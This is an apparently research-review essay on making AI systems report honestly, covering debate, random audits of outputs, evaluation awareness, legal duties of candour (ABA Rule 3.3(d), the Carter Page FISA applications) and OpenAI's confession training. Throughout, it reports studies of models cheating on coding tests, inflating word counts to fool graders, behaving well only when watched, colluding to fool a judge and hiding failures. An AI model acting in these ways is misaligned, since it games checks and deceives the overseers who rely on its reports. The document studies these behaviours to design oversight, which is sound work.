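If a developer removes the opponent and stops training once the model is in use, the argument no longer shows that the error rate will stay steady. During training, a model that is always honest earns the same reward as one that is honest only when it expects a challenge, because the opponent challenges every output. The developer therefore can't tell from good training results which kind of model they have.

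A model may also be able to tell training from use. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the instructions to the model writing the solution said that an opponent called Bob would look for any error in it. A developer who drops the opponent can keep that sentence, which would then be false, or remove it, which would clearly signal to the model that nobody will object.

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied the same ambiguity with monitoring in place of debate. They monitored every training session, so "comply always" and "comply only when watched" earned the same reward. In a model they had built to have certain goals and beliefs, the difference between watched and unwatched behaviour grew during training. Comparison models without those traits mostly showed no such effect. The ambiguity allows a model to become honest only when watched, but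 does not cause this on its own.

Other research suggests that models can often recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it covers internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Models may also recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison in which a newer model recognised tests more often than its predecessor but mentioned them less. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning went on.

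It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what models do. In a quick test that its author calls tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its instructions mentioned that the task measured behaviour. The previous version's cheating hardly changed. However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did.

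These studies are about tests and monitoring, and a model might respond differently to losing an opponent. A more direct experiment would train one model with a critic and another without, tell both that nobody will check their answers, and compare their accuracy. A developer could run it on mathematics problems, where the right answers are known.

### When one error is too many

The safety case fails if a single error can do irreversible damage, because retraining comes too late to undo it. This is true even if the model can't tell training from use. A good game and enough exploration can still make errors rare, but even a 1% error rate is too high for an agent that takes 200 actions.

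Buhl suggests holding the debate before the agent acts, to help choose among several actions the agent proposes. This lowers the risk without removing it, and it requires an opponent again. It might be practical if the developer limited it to irreversible actions, which made up only 0.8% of those in Anthropic's sample, and if they could be reliably identified in advance. Buhl also hopes that people are less likely to misjudge the most serious errors, which seems reasonable for honest mistakes but not for deliberate ones.

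As a compromise for developers who worry about misbehaviour in use, the DeepMind team suggests training the model through debate and then sometimes running the full debate after deployment as well. This works only if both AI systems try to win. Two copies of an already misaligned model could collude to fool the judge, so the team wants debate training to begin before a model is misaligned enough to do that.

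## Challenging a random share of outputs

A developer who doesn't have the resources to debate every output can still debate some of them, and can use the economics of crime to work out how many. In 1968, Gary Becker analysed lawbreakers as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a model that writes answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them.

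### When a flaw stops paying

Suppose that an author gains g from a flaw that nobody detects and loses L from one that a challenger catches. The developer challenges a random share a of outputs, and a challenge exposes an existing flaw with probability q. If flaws come to light in no other way, the detection probability *s* is aq. On average, a flaw then earns the author

(1 − aq)g − aqL.

This is zero or less once aq is at least g/(g + L).

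With g = 1 and q = 0.7, the developer has to challenge about 14% of outputs if L = 9 and 71% if L = 1. If L = 1 and q is below 0.5, even challenging every output isn't enough. Rare challenges can work only with very large penalties. At a rate of 2%, L has to be about 70 times g.

False alarms raise the required share because they penalize some honest authors too. If a challenge also condemns 20% of the sound outputs it examines, the required shares rise from 14% to 19% and from 71% to 83%. In Agarwal and colleagues' version with an unreliable judge, the deterrent effect is also proportional to the difference between the rates at which the judge condemns bad and good answers.

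The condition applies only if the penalty changes the author's behavior. A model's behavior can change because training turns the penalty into lower reward, or because the model predicts a check and adjusts. Neither helps with honest mistakes during deployment, since the model doesn't detect them. If the challenger can't detect a certain kind of flaw, q is zero and no number of challenges will deter that flaw.

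### Random checks in training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested limited checking during training. Their model, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems and could cheat by supplying its own test function for the grader to run. They started with a version that cheated in about 24% of attempts and trained it for 40 more steps. They checked a third of the solutions that passed the first grader against the problem's real tests, which were more reliable. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5.

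When the researchers picked solutions to check at random, the model ended up cheating in 46% to 56% of attempts, about as often as with no checks (53%). This matches the deterrence condition. Compared with an honest failure, an undetected cheat gains 3 and a caught one loses 3, so cheating has the higher expected reward until the developer checks half of the passes. When a third of passes were checked, a cheat earned about 1.5 on average, three times as much as an honest failure.

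Li and colleagues almost eliminated cheating within about ten training steps, with about half as many checks, by changing which solutions they checked. The training method samples 16 solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An undetected cheat is therefore reinforced most strongly when nearly all the other solutions fail, so they checked the groups with the fewest passing solutions first. This worked when they checked 20% of passing solutions, but not when they checked 10%.

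The size of the penalty mattered as much as the targeting of checks. When a caught cheat received the same 0.5 as an honest failure, L was zero, so the condition required certain detection. Even when every passing solution was checked, three runs ended with cheating rates of 1%, 8% and 21%. When only some were checked under this weak penalty, cheating also spread to problems where most solutions passed, which the targeted checks seldom reached.

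A large penalty isn't always enough, however. With a penalty of −11.5 and 40% of passes checked, cheating should not have raised the expected reward, but random checks on whole groups did not stop it in either of two runs. The training method rescales rewards within each group, so a penalty four times as large doesn't discourage cheating four times as strongly. The simple condition is a useful first estimate, but a developer would still have to test the actual training setup.

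Monitoring the training record cannot replace these checks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the record is statistically the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because the rewards depend only on what the judge accepted. Independently checking some answers provides the missing information about whether they are right, but it reduces errors only if the resulting correction outweighs the pressure from the judge's rewards.

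### Telling a model that someone may check

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) provides evidence on how a model behaves when it expects review. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 programming tasks, each with a test that expected the wrong result, so no honest solution could pass. The model cheated on 22. When its instructions said that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, it cheated on 8, and when they said that a person would review the work, it cheated on 6. It solved the ordinary versions of the tasks as often with these instructions as without them.

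The notices may have reduced cheating by reminding the model what the user wanted, rather than by deterring it. They mentioned no penalty, and a plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced cheating further, to 1. Ghosh also offered the model a channel described as unrecorded, and the model used it in none of the four remaining cases of cheating.

Some models respond less than others to the prospect of being challenged. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested a "guardian" cue, named after the criminologists' term for someone whose presence discourages crime. Cheating fell from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6, but it hardly changed for DeepSeek (67% to 63%) or Qwen (68% to 70%). The researchers had not planned this comparison. A developer who relies on the prospect of a challenge to deter cheating should therefore test its effect on the specific model.

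### How little a sample finds

A penalty can deter flaws that the developer would never have found, but finding flaws takes far more checking than deterring them. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, and the developer challenges a random 2%. If challenging a flawed output exposes the flaw with probability q = 0.7, each flaw has a 1.4% chance of being found. The developer would find 1.4 flaws on average, and the chance of finding none is 0.986^100, or about 24%. To find half of the flaws on average, the developer would have to challenge about 71% of all outputs.

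A sample is more useful when flaws share a cause. Copies of the same model tend to repeat the same mistake, whereas an auditor has to catch dishonest officials one at a time. The developer has a 76% chance of finding at least one of the 100 flaws, and if they all share a cause, one example may be enough to track down the rest.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose using samples in this way to test whether staff at AI companies understand the AI-written work they approve. Auditors would question the people responsible, and a failure would lead to closer scrutiny. If 25% of the work would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. In the example above, where 1% of outputs are flawed and a challenge can miss the flaw, it would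 require about 656 challenges.

Checking a random sample of outputs is better for estimating how often a model is wrong than for finding which answers are wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used human checks to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a benchmark where the true figure was 80.5%. With 200 checks, allocated in proportion to the number of answers at each level of the model's confidence, the typical error was about 2.5 percentage points. Using the same number of checks at every level raised the error to 4.6 points.

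Repeated sampling improves the chance of finding flaws that persist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who examines 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and spots a deficiency in an examined control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular deficiency is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The 69% figure assumes that the audits are independent, but a challenger who can't recognise a flaw this year will probably miss it next year too.

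### Choosing which outputs to challenge

Developers can prevent more harm with the same number of challenges by concentrating them on high-stakes outputs. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 outputs are changes to payment code, where a flaw does 100 times as much harm as elsewhere, and 1% of outputs are flawed in both groups. Spreading 200 challenges evenly catches 1.4 flaws on average and prevents 1.4% of the total harm. Using 160 of them on payment code and 40 on the other outputs also catches 1.4 flaws on average, but prevents about 19% of the harm.

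The drawback is that a flaw in any of the other 9,500 outputs now has only a 0.3% chance of being detected. Deterring such a flaw would take a penalty about 340 times the gain from it, so an author who knows how the developer allocates challenges can put its flaws in those outputs. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random, though mainly so that auditors can track trends. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a review's priority should also depend on its cost and on whether the reviewer could do anything about an error.

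The author can know the overall rate of challenges, but it must not be able to predict which outputs the developer will challenge. If it can, it will put its flaws in the other outputs, where the probability of detection is zero regardless of the overall rate. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore randomises which claims an auditor checks, because a predictable audit is ineffective against an agent that games the system. Agarwal and colleagues propose making the random draw only after the author has finished its answer, and keeping the result hidden.

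A backlog can undermine any of these schemes unnoticed. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated AI agents that allocate scarce resources. Agents reviewing their own decisions flagged under 1% of them, while a separate auditor flagged 7% to 62%, depending on the policy it enforced. Under heavy load, the auditor judged cases just as well but reached far fewer. Reviewing the riskiest cases first recovered part of the loss. A developer still needs to record which outputs the challenger examined.

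### Why challengers stop looking

A challenger who earns money only by finding flaws must find enough of them to cover the cost of checking. Suppose a check costs 1, a catch pays 50, and the probability of catching a flaw when checking a flawed output is q = 0.7. Checking then covers its cost only if at least 2.9% of outputs are flawed. If the threat of a challenge keeps the rate below that, the challenger will stop checking, and producing flawed outputs will become worthwhile again.

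An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain and posts the results, which take effect unless someone disputes them within a set period. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, explains that the people meant to check the results have no reason to do so if there are never any errors. They may also hope that somebody else is checking. Blockchain researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma.

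Economists study such situations as inspection games, in which one side decides whether to comply and the other whether to inspect. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, suppose the auditor loses 1 point for each check and gains 10 for each bad answer it catches, with no further penalty for fruitless checks. Checking then breaks even when 10% of answers are bad, so that is the share of bad answers in equilibrium. Surprisingly, raising the author's penalty leads the auditor to check less often and leaves that share unchanged, while raising the auditor's reward for each catch to 20 points cuts it to 5%. Training won't necessarily settle at this equilibrium. A developer can also avoid the problem by fixing the rate of checks in advance instead of leaving it to the auditor.

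Something similar happened when Agarwal and colleagues trained two language models together, an author that wrote code and an auditor that looked for bugs. Under one fixed set of rewards, the author improved, but partway through training the auditor raised no objection 99.7% of the time, so most remaining errors went unnoticed. Adjusting the rewards during training worked better and reduced the share of wrong answers from 62% to 29%, partly because the author learned to decline problems it would probably get wrong. The researchers ran each version only once.

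### Planting errors and paying outsiders

One remedy is to plant errors so that checkers always have something to find. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes how Truebit, a system for checking outsourced computation, makes participants occasionally post wrong results on purpose. Arbitrum, a rollup, instead introduced attention challenges, which penalize inattentive checkers. *Looking for Attention* (2025) gives a detailed design for random tests of this kind.

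In the example where a catch pays 50, planting errors in 2.9% of outputs would make checking worthwhile even if the author never made a mistake. On average, the developer would then pay out exactly what the checking costs, so planting errors would get the checking done but not reduce its cost.

Planted errors also provide an estimate of q, which developers otherwise seldom know. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known-bad outputs into those that human overseers are asked to approve and measuring how many they catch. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%, and also catches 7 real errors, there were probably about 10 real errors in total. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command used the same method. The less the planted errors resemble real ones, the less reliable the estimate is. A critic in training might also learn to recognise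 the planted errors, and somebody has to remove them before anyone uses the output.

Developers can also reward outside challengers, as software companies do with bounties for reports of security holes. Rollups add a deposit to discourage baseless objections. Challengers lose the deposit if they are wrong and receive part of the money staked by whoever posted the result if they are right. With a reward of 50 and a deposit of 10, a challenger expects to profit from objecting if they see more than a 17% chance of being right. Without a deposit, the slightest suspicion would be enough. A larger deposit reduces false alarms but also deters people with reasonable doubts.

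### Road building in Indonesia

The best field evidence on random challenge concerns people rather than AI. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Before construction began, randomly selected villages were told that government auditors would certainly inspect their project and read the findings aloud at a village meeting. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and used local prices and wages to estimate what each road had really cost.

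Missing spending on the main road items averaged 27.7% in the villages without the extra audits and 19.2% in those with them (p = .058). A broader measure that included culverts and walls showed a similar fall (p = .034). The threat of an audit seems to have caused the fall, because the engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already been audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit.

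Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, so the remaining problem was q or L. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or a skipped procedure rather than proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. Some corruption may also have moved to where auditors weren't looking, since officials under audit gave more project jobs to their relatives.

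Olken also tried letting everyone act as a challenger. In some villages, he had hundreds of invitations sent out to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending didn't fall significantly overall. Less money for wages went missing, but just as much money for materials did. Workers had a personal reason to check their pay, but anyone could leave checking the materials to their neighbours. Similarly, users of an AI system might report a wrong bill but not a security hole that affects everyone a little.

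### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how to keep auditors honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half received a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

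Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The reform made such false reports 80% less likely. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because owners expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the results held when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so the same auditors were evidently more honest under the new incentives.

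Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They expected each change's effect to depend on the others. Repeated readings, for example, would be less effective if plants could still choose auditors with a reputation for leniency.

An AI team that picks the critic for its own product, and can replace a critic that objects too often, is in the same position as the factories. The Gujarat reform suggests letting someone else choose the critic and recheck a random share of its verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar check for training, in which a judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Whenever the judge finds a flaw the auditor missed, both the author and the auditor could lose reward, so the auditor couldn't gain by staying silent. Their coding experiment didn't include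 this step.

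## The legal duty to disclose adverse facts when heard alone

Random challenges still need somebody to make them. A court that hears only one side often has nobody to challenge that side, so it imposes a duty of candour, which requires the side to report the facts that hurt its own case.

In an ordinary trial, lawyers must not lie or offer evidence they know to be false, and they must tell the judge about directly adverse legal authority that the other side has missed. But they can usually keep quiet about harmful facts, because finding those is the opponent's job. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, removes this freedom in ex parte proceedings, where only one side is heard. Under Nebraska's version (Nebraska Judicial Branch, *Candor toward the tribunal*), a lawyer heard alone "shall inform the tribunal of all material facts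 known to the lawyer" that will enable it to make an informed decision, even if those facts are adverse. According to the official comment, the judge must give the absent party just consideration. The judge can't do that without the facts, so the lawyer has a matching duty to supply them.

### What the rule covers

An application for a temporary restraining order is the standard example of an ex parte proceeding. The ABA's *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* (2016) describes a less obvious example, Eagan v. Jackson. Sharon Eagan had been catastrophically injured in a car accident. Her brother Eugene Keith, a lawyer who became her guardian, hired another lawyer to sue for her and stood to receive a third of that lawyer's fee. At a hearing to approve a $1.2 million settlement, Keith told the judge that the settlement was fair and endorsed the fee. Nobody mentioned his share.

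The court applied Rule 3.3(d) even though the main defendant knew about the hearing and chose not to attend. This makes sense because the defendant presumably didn't care how the other side's lawyers divided their money, and Eagan, who had reason to care, depended on Keith to speak for her. Notifying an opponent gives little protection if the opponent has no interest in raising the fact that matters.

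A fact can be material even if it would not have changed the decision. Jesse Goodsell, a Mississippi lawyer, forged his client's signature on a motion for a restraining order. The judge who heard the motion testified that knowing about the forgery would have made no difference. The Mississippi Supreme Court still found the forgery material and suspended Goodsell for six months for this and other violations.

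The meaning of "known" is less clear. According to the ABA chapter, lawyers can break the rule through careless omissions or by failing to make reasonable checks before asserting something. That stretches the text, which mentions only facts the lawyer knows, but it has a practical purpose, since a duty limited to actual knowledge would give lawyers a reason to avoid learning adverse facts.

The rule also leaves some doubt about whether the duty in paragraph (d) to volunteer adverse facts overrides client confidentiality. The sentence that expressly overrides confidentiality applies only to the duties not to mislead a court.

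Sanctions can be severe when a breach is discovered. Bobbie Humphrey, a Louisiana lawyer, obtained a restraining order for her sister by falsely presenting her brother-in-law's office as the family home, which led to his eviction from the office. The state's supreme court disbarred her for this and unrelated violations. The eviction would have alerted Humphrey's brother-in-law to the breach, but Keith's fee was discovered only because the judge noticed discrepancies in the figures and asked for a list of referral fees.

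### A hearing with no opponent that isn't ex parte

People who claim disability benefits from the US Social Security Administration can have a hearing before an administrative law judge. The claimant may bring a lawyer, but nobody appears for the government. In 98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1, the North Carolina State Bar considered the case of a lawyer who had asked a client's own doctor for a letter about the disability. The doctor replied that the client wasn't disabled. The State Bar decided the lawyer did not have to show the letter to the judge.

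The State Bar reasoned that Rule 3.3(d) makes up for the lack of an opponent, and that there was nothing to make up for here because the agency had assembled a written record before the hearing and the judge had the power to investigate. It therefore saw a "balance of presentation" and left it to the agency and the judge to find the evidence against the claim.

The judge's power to investigate is a weak substitute for an opponent here, because the judge has no particular reason to look for a letter that only the doctor and the lawyer know about. The judge also can't infer much from the absence of a letter, because many lawyers never ask for one. Similarly, a judge can't assume that a coding agent is hiding a bad test result when the agent may not have run the test. The State Bar nevertheless treated the power to investigate as a sufficient substitute, and lifted the duty to disclose in a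 hearing where nobody else was likely to produce the letter.

Lawyers had noticed the opening well before that opinion. A Social Security hearings office asked the Alabama State Bar (1993) whether these hearings were ex parte under Rule 3.3(d). The office complained that well-known lawyers were teaching, at seminars and on videotape, that lawyers had no duty to submit evidence that might hurt their clients.

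The Social Security Administration's *Submission of Evidence in Disability Claims* (2015) largely closed the gap. The agency had proposed the change a year earlier, after allegations that some representatives were deliberately withholding unfavourable evidence. Claimants must now submit or disclose all evidence known to them that "relates" to their claim, whether or not it helps, and their representatives must help them do so. Earlier wording had suggested that they only had to submit "material" evidence. The agency dropped that test because it left claimants or their lawyers to decide what was material, which takes legal judgment.

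Some commenters objected that unfavourable evidence can be wrong or come from a biased doctor. The agency answered that claimants can explain why such evidence deserves little weight. Others worried that lawyers would have to betray their clients, so the rule exempts privileged conversations and the lawyer's own notes and analysis, but not a doctor's written opinion.

But a lawyer does not have to request a written opinion. He can telephone the doctor, learn that the opinion is unfavorable, and keep his notes private. The new rule therefore stops lawyers from hiding a letter like the one in the North Carolina case, but gives them a reason not to request one. The penalties are also narrower than the duty, because a fine under the 2004 statute still requires that the fact be material and that the person knew or should have known it was.

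An AI agent that must report every test it runs may learn to run fewer tests. A developer who copies the broad duty can close this loophole by specifying which tests the agent must run. The Social Security Administration, by contrast, chose not to make claimants gather evidence from every source.

### Losing the order as well as the argument

English law takes a stricter approach when a party asks a court for an order without telling the other side, for example to freeze a bank account. The applicant must give "full and frank disclosure" of all material facts. The Court of Appeal gave the leading modern statement of this duty in Brink's Mat v Elcombe (1988). The duty covers facts the applicant knows and facts it would have learned by making proper inquiries. How much inquiry is proper depends on the urgency and on how much damage the order could do. The court, not the applicant, decides what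 is material.

If the applicant left out something material, the court can discharge the order, even if it would have granted the same order with full disclosure. It can also keep the order in force or grant a new one. An innocent omission counts in the applicant's favour but isn't a complete excuse.

The risk of losing even a deserved order gives an applicant a reason to disclose adverse facts. Suppose an applicant has a 90% chance of getting an order if it hides a bad fact and a 60% chance if it discloses it. If the court's only response to discovering the fact is to decide again with the full story, the applicant is back to a 60% chance, so hiding the fact is never worse for it than disclosing, however likely discovery is. If the court instead cancels the order whenever it discovers the omission, hiding the fact helps the applicant only when the chance of discovery is below one in three.

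An omission is usually likely to be discovered, because the defendant receives the order and the evidence behind it and has a strong incentive to look for what was left out. In the Brink's Mat case, however, Lord Justice Slade complained that defendants were rushing to court to allege non-disclosure on slender grounds. A developer who punished every omission by an AI system would probably face similarly trivial objections.

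American criminal law is closer to the lenient version. In Franks v. Delaware (1978), the US Supreme Court allowed defendants to challenge the police affidavit behind a search warrant, but set a demanding test. To get a hearing, the defendant must make a substantial showing that the affidavit contained a false statement, that the officer made it deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant depended on it. If the defendant proves the deliberate or reckless falsehood at the hearing, the judge disregards the false statement and decides whether the rest of the affidavit would have justified the warrant. If it would, the court does not exclude the evidence. Lower courts have extended the test to omissions by adding the missing fact and deciding whether the affidavit would still have justified the warrant.

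Franks therefore doesn't penalise carelessness, or a lie if the warrant would have been valid without it. It also mainly helps defendants whom prosecutors charge using the evidence. If the police search someone's house and find nothing, there is no evidence to exclude, though that person may be able to sue for damages.

### Surveillance orders that nobody contests later

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a US court that approves secret surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the court can renew it. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's Inspector General, told the Senate in *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (2019) that targets of ordinary wiretaps and search warrants may be able to challenge them in court afterwards, but that FISA orders had not faced such scrutiny. Unlike the English applicant, the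 government had little reason to expect that an opponent would ever read its application.

The court's rules require every application to contain all material facts. In 2001, after the court complained about errors in 75 applications, the FBI added a check called the Woods procedures. The agent in charge of the case compiles a file with a supporting document for each factual statement, and a supervisor reviews the file and signs a form.

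The best-known failure concerns Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI obtained four successive orders to monitor him, covering about 11 months. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and at least 17 across all four. The reviewers examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses.

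The application cited Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as evidence against him, but left out facts that made those contacts count in his favour. Another US agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, he had told that agency about some of the contacts, and an employee there considered him candid. When a Justice Department lawyer asked the FBI agent about any such relationship, the agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the FBI already had a document showing otherwise.

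The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to investigate Trump's ties to Russia. In January 2017, the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted key parts of the reports. Two later applications described the source to the court as "truthful and cooperative" without mentioning the contradictions. The phrase may have been accurate, but it suggested that the source had confirmed Steele's reports.

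The Woods procedures were badly suited to catching omissions. They checked whether each statement in an application had support, and for a statement from an informant, they required only proof that the informant had said it. An application could pass the check and still omit every fact in the target's favour.

More reviewers didn't help much either, because they depended on the same agents for their facts. Senior officials gave this application more scrutiny than usual, and the investigators expected outsiders to examine it closely one day. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no evidence that the agents had misled anyone on purpose, but it also found no satisfactory explanation for the errors. In most instances, agents said they didn't know or remember why they had left something out, that it might have been an oversight, or that it hadn't seemed relevant or significant. The Inspector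 General's office thought agents may have relied on their own judgment of a fact's importance instead of leaving that judgment to the department's lawyers or the court.

An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, did falsify evidence. The official who had to swear to the last application wanted a definite answer about Page's relationship with the other agency, and Clinesmith inserted the words "not a source" into an email from that agency. He later pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received 12 months' probation. The Justice Department also conceded to the court that the last two orders had lacked probable cause. So at least some of what the FBI left out probably affected the result, though the review declined to speculate about that.

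### Missing paperwork and missing facts

To find out whether the Page case was unusual, auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications to monitor other Americans. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI couldn't find the original Woods file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported statements, with an average of about 20 per application.

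The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports the results of the FBI and Justice Department's review of the problems, many of which turned out to be minor.

| Finding in the 29 applications | Number |
|---|---|
| Errors the department judged material | 4 |
| Statements that departed from the source document | 93 |
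| Wrong dates | 42 |
| Typographical errors | 38 |
| Statements with no supporting document anywhere | 17 |
| Information credited to the wrong source | 15 |
| Statements whose support was outside the Woods file | 209 |

The last row counts missing paperwork. The rows above it add up to another 209, the errors the department reported to the court. In the first 14 applications it reviewed, the department flagged 64 of about 2,651 factual statements, or 2.4%. At least 183 Woods files were missing or incomplete across the more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020, or about 2.6%.

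The four material errors occurred in three applications. In one, the FBI reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that he had done so to provoke law enforcement officers. Another omitted a required statement about an informant's reliability. The department concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined the court's finding of probable cause.

But the department was judging its own applications, and some of its classifications look lenient. For example, it called an error about a target's trip abroad immaterial. The application said he had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, but the file named a country on a different continent.

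These figures don't measure how often the FBI leaves out facts in a target's favour, because the auditors compared statements with the documents in the Woods files and did not look for relevant information that an application had omitted. The 17 problems in the Page applications came from a far deeper search of a single case. Four material errors in 29 applications are therefore not evidence that serious omissions are rare. The auditors also chose the 29 by judgment, not at random, so the error counts don't give a reliable rate for all applications either.

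The FBI and the Justice Department had already found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications through their own checks, but described none of them as material in their reports. Lawyers in FBI field offices had found about 250 of these problems. The Justice Department office that was supposed to decide what was material told the auditors that it hadn't formally received the lawyers' results. Field offices also knew in advance which applications would be reviewed, and had time to find missing documents. Supervisors were supposed to verify every Woods file, but the auditors usually found only a signature, much like an approval without comments on a pull request.

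### Repairs to the surveillance process

In 2019, Horowitz recommended that the form agents use to request surveillance ask for information that "tends to disprove" the case against the target. The change is sensible because an agent who is asked directly can't as easily say later that a fact hadn't seemed relevant. But the agent's answer to the department's lawyer about Page shows the limits of asking directly.

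In May 2020, the Justice Department began reviewing a sample of applications for material omissions, which the Woods procedures had never covered. It also planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications its regular accuracy reviews would examine. Since July 2021, the agents running each case have had to swear to the facts. Before that, a headquarters manager usually did so, often without knowing the case in detail. The department's Inspector General still wanted clearer rules for supervisors and suggested that someone independent of the investigation verify the files, because people who believe in a case may see support that isn't there.

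In April 2024, Congress also required a sworn statement of facts in these applications and restricted the use of political opposition research and press reports. Some oversight has since weakened. In 2025, the FBI closed the Office of Internal Auditing, which it had set up after the Page affair to check its compliance, and moved the work to another division. Outside advisers sometimes argue before the court, but they can do little about a fact that the FBI has kept from everyone.

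### How the duty differs for an AI system

It is in some ways easier to establish what an AI system knew than what a person knew. Investigators had to use documents and interviews to reconstruct what FBI agents knew, whereas a log that a coding agent can't edit shows whether a test failed before the agent described the code as working. As with voluntary disclosure, the log doesn't reveal doubts that the model never wrote down.

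Deciding which facts to report is difficult in both settings. The Page case shows the risk of leaving the choice to the speaker, but a duty to report everything could overwhelm the judge. The 14 surveillance applications averaged about 190 factual statements each, and a long agent run can produce far more. A developer could require the agent to disclose everything to a separate AI system that selects what the human judge sees, but the human would then depend on that selection. A short list of facts that the agent must always report, such as failed tests and skipped steps, would be easier to enforce.

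Finding omissions afterwards can take much less work with an AI agent than it took the Inspector General with the FBI's surveillance applications. A developer can keep complete records and search a random sample of them for facts that the agent left out. If nobody does this, the agent has as little reason to expect exposure as the FBI had.

Disbarment would not deter a model, so the sanction has to work through training. The English rule suggests penalising an omission even when the output is good, just as a court can discharge an order that the applicant could have won honestly. If a developer rewards only the result, an agent that hides a failed test will be rewarded for the concealment as well when its code turns out to be fine.

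## Training AI systems to report facts against their own outputs

If a single reward covers both a model's work and its report on that work, a model that admits to a failed test usually receives a lower reward than one that hides it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for avoiding this problem, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model answers as usual, and a system message then prompts it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgment calls.

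In training, a separate reward model scores whether these parts of the confession are complete and accurate. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and reports it in the confession can earn both rewards.

In one example, a user asked for a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model got the lengths wrong but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. The model then reported in its confession that the letter had not met the word counts.

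OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke scheming, cheating, hallucination and instruction violations. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it hid or missed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22% if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, and 11% if it did so in 40%.

### Does separating the rewards remove the motive to conceal?

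A model can also fool the grader of its confession, so rewarding the confession separately from the answer helps only if honesty is the easier way to earn the confession's reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) argues that it usually is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward. If denying the cheating would fool the confession's grader half the time, an honest confession earns more than a denial as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. The grader should accept it that often, because the model can point to the line where it cheated.

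OpenAI tested this by having a weak judge grade both the answers and the confessions on word-count tasks. As training went on, the judge missed more of the failed answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Word counts are a favourable case, though, because anyone can check a sentence once the model has pointed to it.

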